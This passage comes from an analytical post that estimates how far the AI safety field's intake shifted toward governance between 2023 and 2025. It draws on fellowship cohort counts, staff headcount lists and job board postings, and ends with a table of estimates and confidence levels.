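|---|---|---|---|
| MATS places | 123 | About 167 | 185 |
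| of which governance | 0 | 13 to 17 | About 17 |
| GovAI places | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| IAPS places | 0 | 12 | 27 |
| All places | 147 | About 215 | 293 |
| Governance share | 16% | 28% to 30% | 43% |

The MATS figure for 2025 combines the eight governance fellows on the Summer 2025 posters with about nine for Winter 2025-26, an estimate that assumes Kidd's 10% figure for mentors also applies to fellows. GovAI gives two totals for 2025, 74 participants in its director's note and 81 in its section on talent. It also reports a 125% increase on the year before in the talent section, which matches 81 because GovAI had 36 fellows in 2024. Using 74 instead lowers the pooled share for 2025 to 41%.

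Applying the formula to each year separately gives very different results:

- Between 2023 and 2024 the pooled share rose by 12 to 14 points. Six to eight came from inside MATS and about six from the growth of GovAI and the opening of IAPS.
- Between 2024 and 2025 it rose by about 13 points, and practically all of that came from growth. The part from inside MATS was somewhere between −1 and +1.

Over the two years, about 7 of the 26 points came from inside a programme.

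The part of the shift that comes from growth is real. There were far more governance places in 2025 than in 2023, and the field's intake changed as a result. But the people who took those places had applied to governance programmes, and nothing in the counts suggests that they would otherwise have done technical research. Only the change within mixed programmes is relevant to whether newcomers switched, and even that reflects mentor selection as well as preference.

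The pool's main weakness is that it omits most technical programmes. Governance places in the three programmes roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from about 63 to 125, while MATS grew by about a tenth. For the governance share of all fellowships to have stayed flat, technical places would also have had to double, so the omitted programmes would have needed to add at least 130 technical places in a year. That is a large increase, but it is possible, since Thomas-Walters's audit covered 17 talent programmes.

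Adding ERA, a mixed programme, changes the result less. If 20 of its 30 fellows worked on governance in 2024 (a proportion Akash reported second-hand) and 21 of 30 did in 2025, the second year's rise is 11 points instead of 13.

### Headcounts in the wider field

One outside check on the cohort data is the number of people already working in the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the non-technical share of AI safety staff at 25% in 2022 and 45% in 2025, but because of its method, these figures are much weaker evidence of a large shift than they first appear.

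Its author listed organisations, recorded when each one started, and estimated its current full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The final number for each organisation was "an intuitive guess". For past years, the author assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. GovAI, for example, counts as 40 people from 2018 onward, although by its own account it grew from around 30 staff to 40 during 2025. When a commenter objected that the 2015 estimate was too high, the author agreed and gave this assumption as the reason.

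The 25% comes from an earlier post with a shorter list of organisations and a different rule, under which each one began with a single person and grew in a straight line. So the rise from 25% to 45% compares two methods as well as two years. Anyone can redo the sum for 2022 using only the 2025 list:

| Assumption about 2022 | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
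| The original 2022 estimate | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2025 list, every organisation always at its current size | 386 | 294 | 43% |
| 2025 list, straight-line growth from one person | About 160 | About 160 | About 50% |

The 2025 list has 604 technical and 489 non-technical staff, which makes it 45% non-technical. (The post rounds 489 up to 500.) The non-technical share therefore rose by 20 points, rose by two or fell by five, depending on the comparison. Non-technical work grew in absolute terms in all three comparisons, but its share grew by much only in the first, which mixes two lists. The non-technical category is also broader than governance, since it includes forecasting, advocacy and support for whistleblowers.

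The list is more useful for smaller groups, because the dates when organisations opened don't depend on guesses about their past size. Its three evaluation organisations, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, all date from 2023 and now have about 100 of the 604 technical staff. Counted at current sizes, the organisations doing agent foundations or other theoretical research that were active in 2022 had 21 people, and those active now have 12. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accounts for nearly all of that fall. The technical list has it closing in 2024 with ten people, and the non-technical list has it starting the same year with five people doing advocacy. This is the clearest case of the commonly described shift from theory to governance, and it happened among established staff, not newcomers.

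### Job advertisements

Job advertisements change sooner than headcounts and can be dated to the month. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, runs a job board for work it considers high-impact. According to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the board posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high through 2024. Government and company jobs each briefly overtook nonprofit jobs in early 2024.

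Staff choose what to post on the 80,000 Hours job board. Policy roles rose at about the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings, so staff may have been looking harder for those jobs. The organisation also says it has become better at finding jobs over the years, which would inflate the growth in the total.

Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) uses the newest dataset, which comes from the same board and covers AI safety and security postings from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. The board tags each posting with one or more skills, and Zurek counted the tags and their combinations. The research tag appeared on 43% of postings, policy on 24% and information security on 19%. Nearly half of the postings tagged policy were also tagged research.

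Zurek pooled the three years, so the 24% figure can't show a trend. The "strategy" tag, which the board introduced in mid-2024, allows a rough estimate of overall growth. The 298 postings with that tag were 12.2% of all postings after 1 June 2024, which implies about 1,210 postings before that date and 2,440 after it, or roughly 83 a month before and 115 a month after. Demand was still growing after the surge of 2023, although Zurek's figures don't show whether policy's share of it grew too. Counting the policy tag by quarter would answer that. Zurek has the data and has already shared them with at least one reader who asked.

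Neither source has a tag for evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for 215 of the postings, more than half of all postings from public institutions, and its advertisements listed research skills (54%) more often than policy skills (39%). Counting by policy tag would miss much of its testing work, while counting by employer would put all of that work under government.

### Whether fellowships lead or follow

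MATS's shift toward governance followed the job market. Advertisements for policy skills rose after mid-2023, and MATS's first sizeable group of governance fellows arrived about a year later. If the fellows had arrived first, their availability could have led employers to advertise for those skills.

GovAI doubled its intake from 12 to 24 in 2023, the same year that the advertisements rose, and annual totals can't show which came first. After that, growth in places followed growth in applications. Applications rose fourteenfold in 2024 while places rose by half, and in 2025 places more than doubled while applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000. MATS's two rounds over the same period drew about a third more applicants than the two before them, according to the unofficial analysis. Interest in governance fellowships was therefore still growing faster than interest in MATS.

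Fellowships were also too small to have filled most of the new jobs. GovAI found that about 60% of its alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. If that rate holds for the 72 people who took its fellowship from 2022 to 2024, about 43 of them went into such roles. The non-technical organisations founded since 2023 have 195 staff in total on the 2025 list, so even if all 43 had joined them, more than three-quarters of the staff would have come from elsewhere.

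Training for evaluation work came before the employers, or at least didn't lag behind them. A third of MATS's projects already involved evaluations or demonstrations in summer 2023, the year all three evaluation organisations on the list started.

### The estimate

The last column gives the judged probability that the true value lies in the stated range. Survey bias doesn't affect these figures because they are based on counts of places.

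| Quantity | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First sizeable group of governance fellows at MATS | Summer 2024 | 95% |
| Governance share at MATS, Winter 2024-25 to Summer 2025 | 7% to 14% | 90% |
| Speed of the change at MATS | Most of it within one or two rounds, then roughly level until at least mid-2025 | 75% |
| Governance share at MATS, Summer 2026 | 6% to 21% | 80% |
| Change in evaluations at MATS, Winter 2023-24 to Summer 2025 | Between a fall of 11 points and a rise of 14 | 90% |
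| Pooled governance share of MATS, GovAI and IAPS | 16% in 2023, 28% to 30% in 2024, 41% to 43% in 2025 | 85% |
| Part of the pooled rise from inside programmes | 6 to 8 of about 26 points | 70% |
| Governance share across all fellowships rose, 2023 to 2025 | Yes, by an unknown amount | 75% |
| MATS's governance intake followed the job market | By about a year | 60% |

The range for evaluations comes from the same interval method as the earlier comparison of two winters. Its confidence is slightly below the nominal 95% because the two cohorts used different labels. The table omits the change in the share of theory work because the strict and broad definitions each cover so few fellows, at so few dates, that any range would be at least as wide as the shares themselves.
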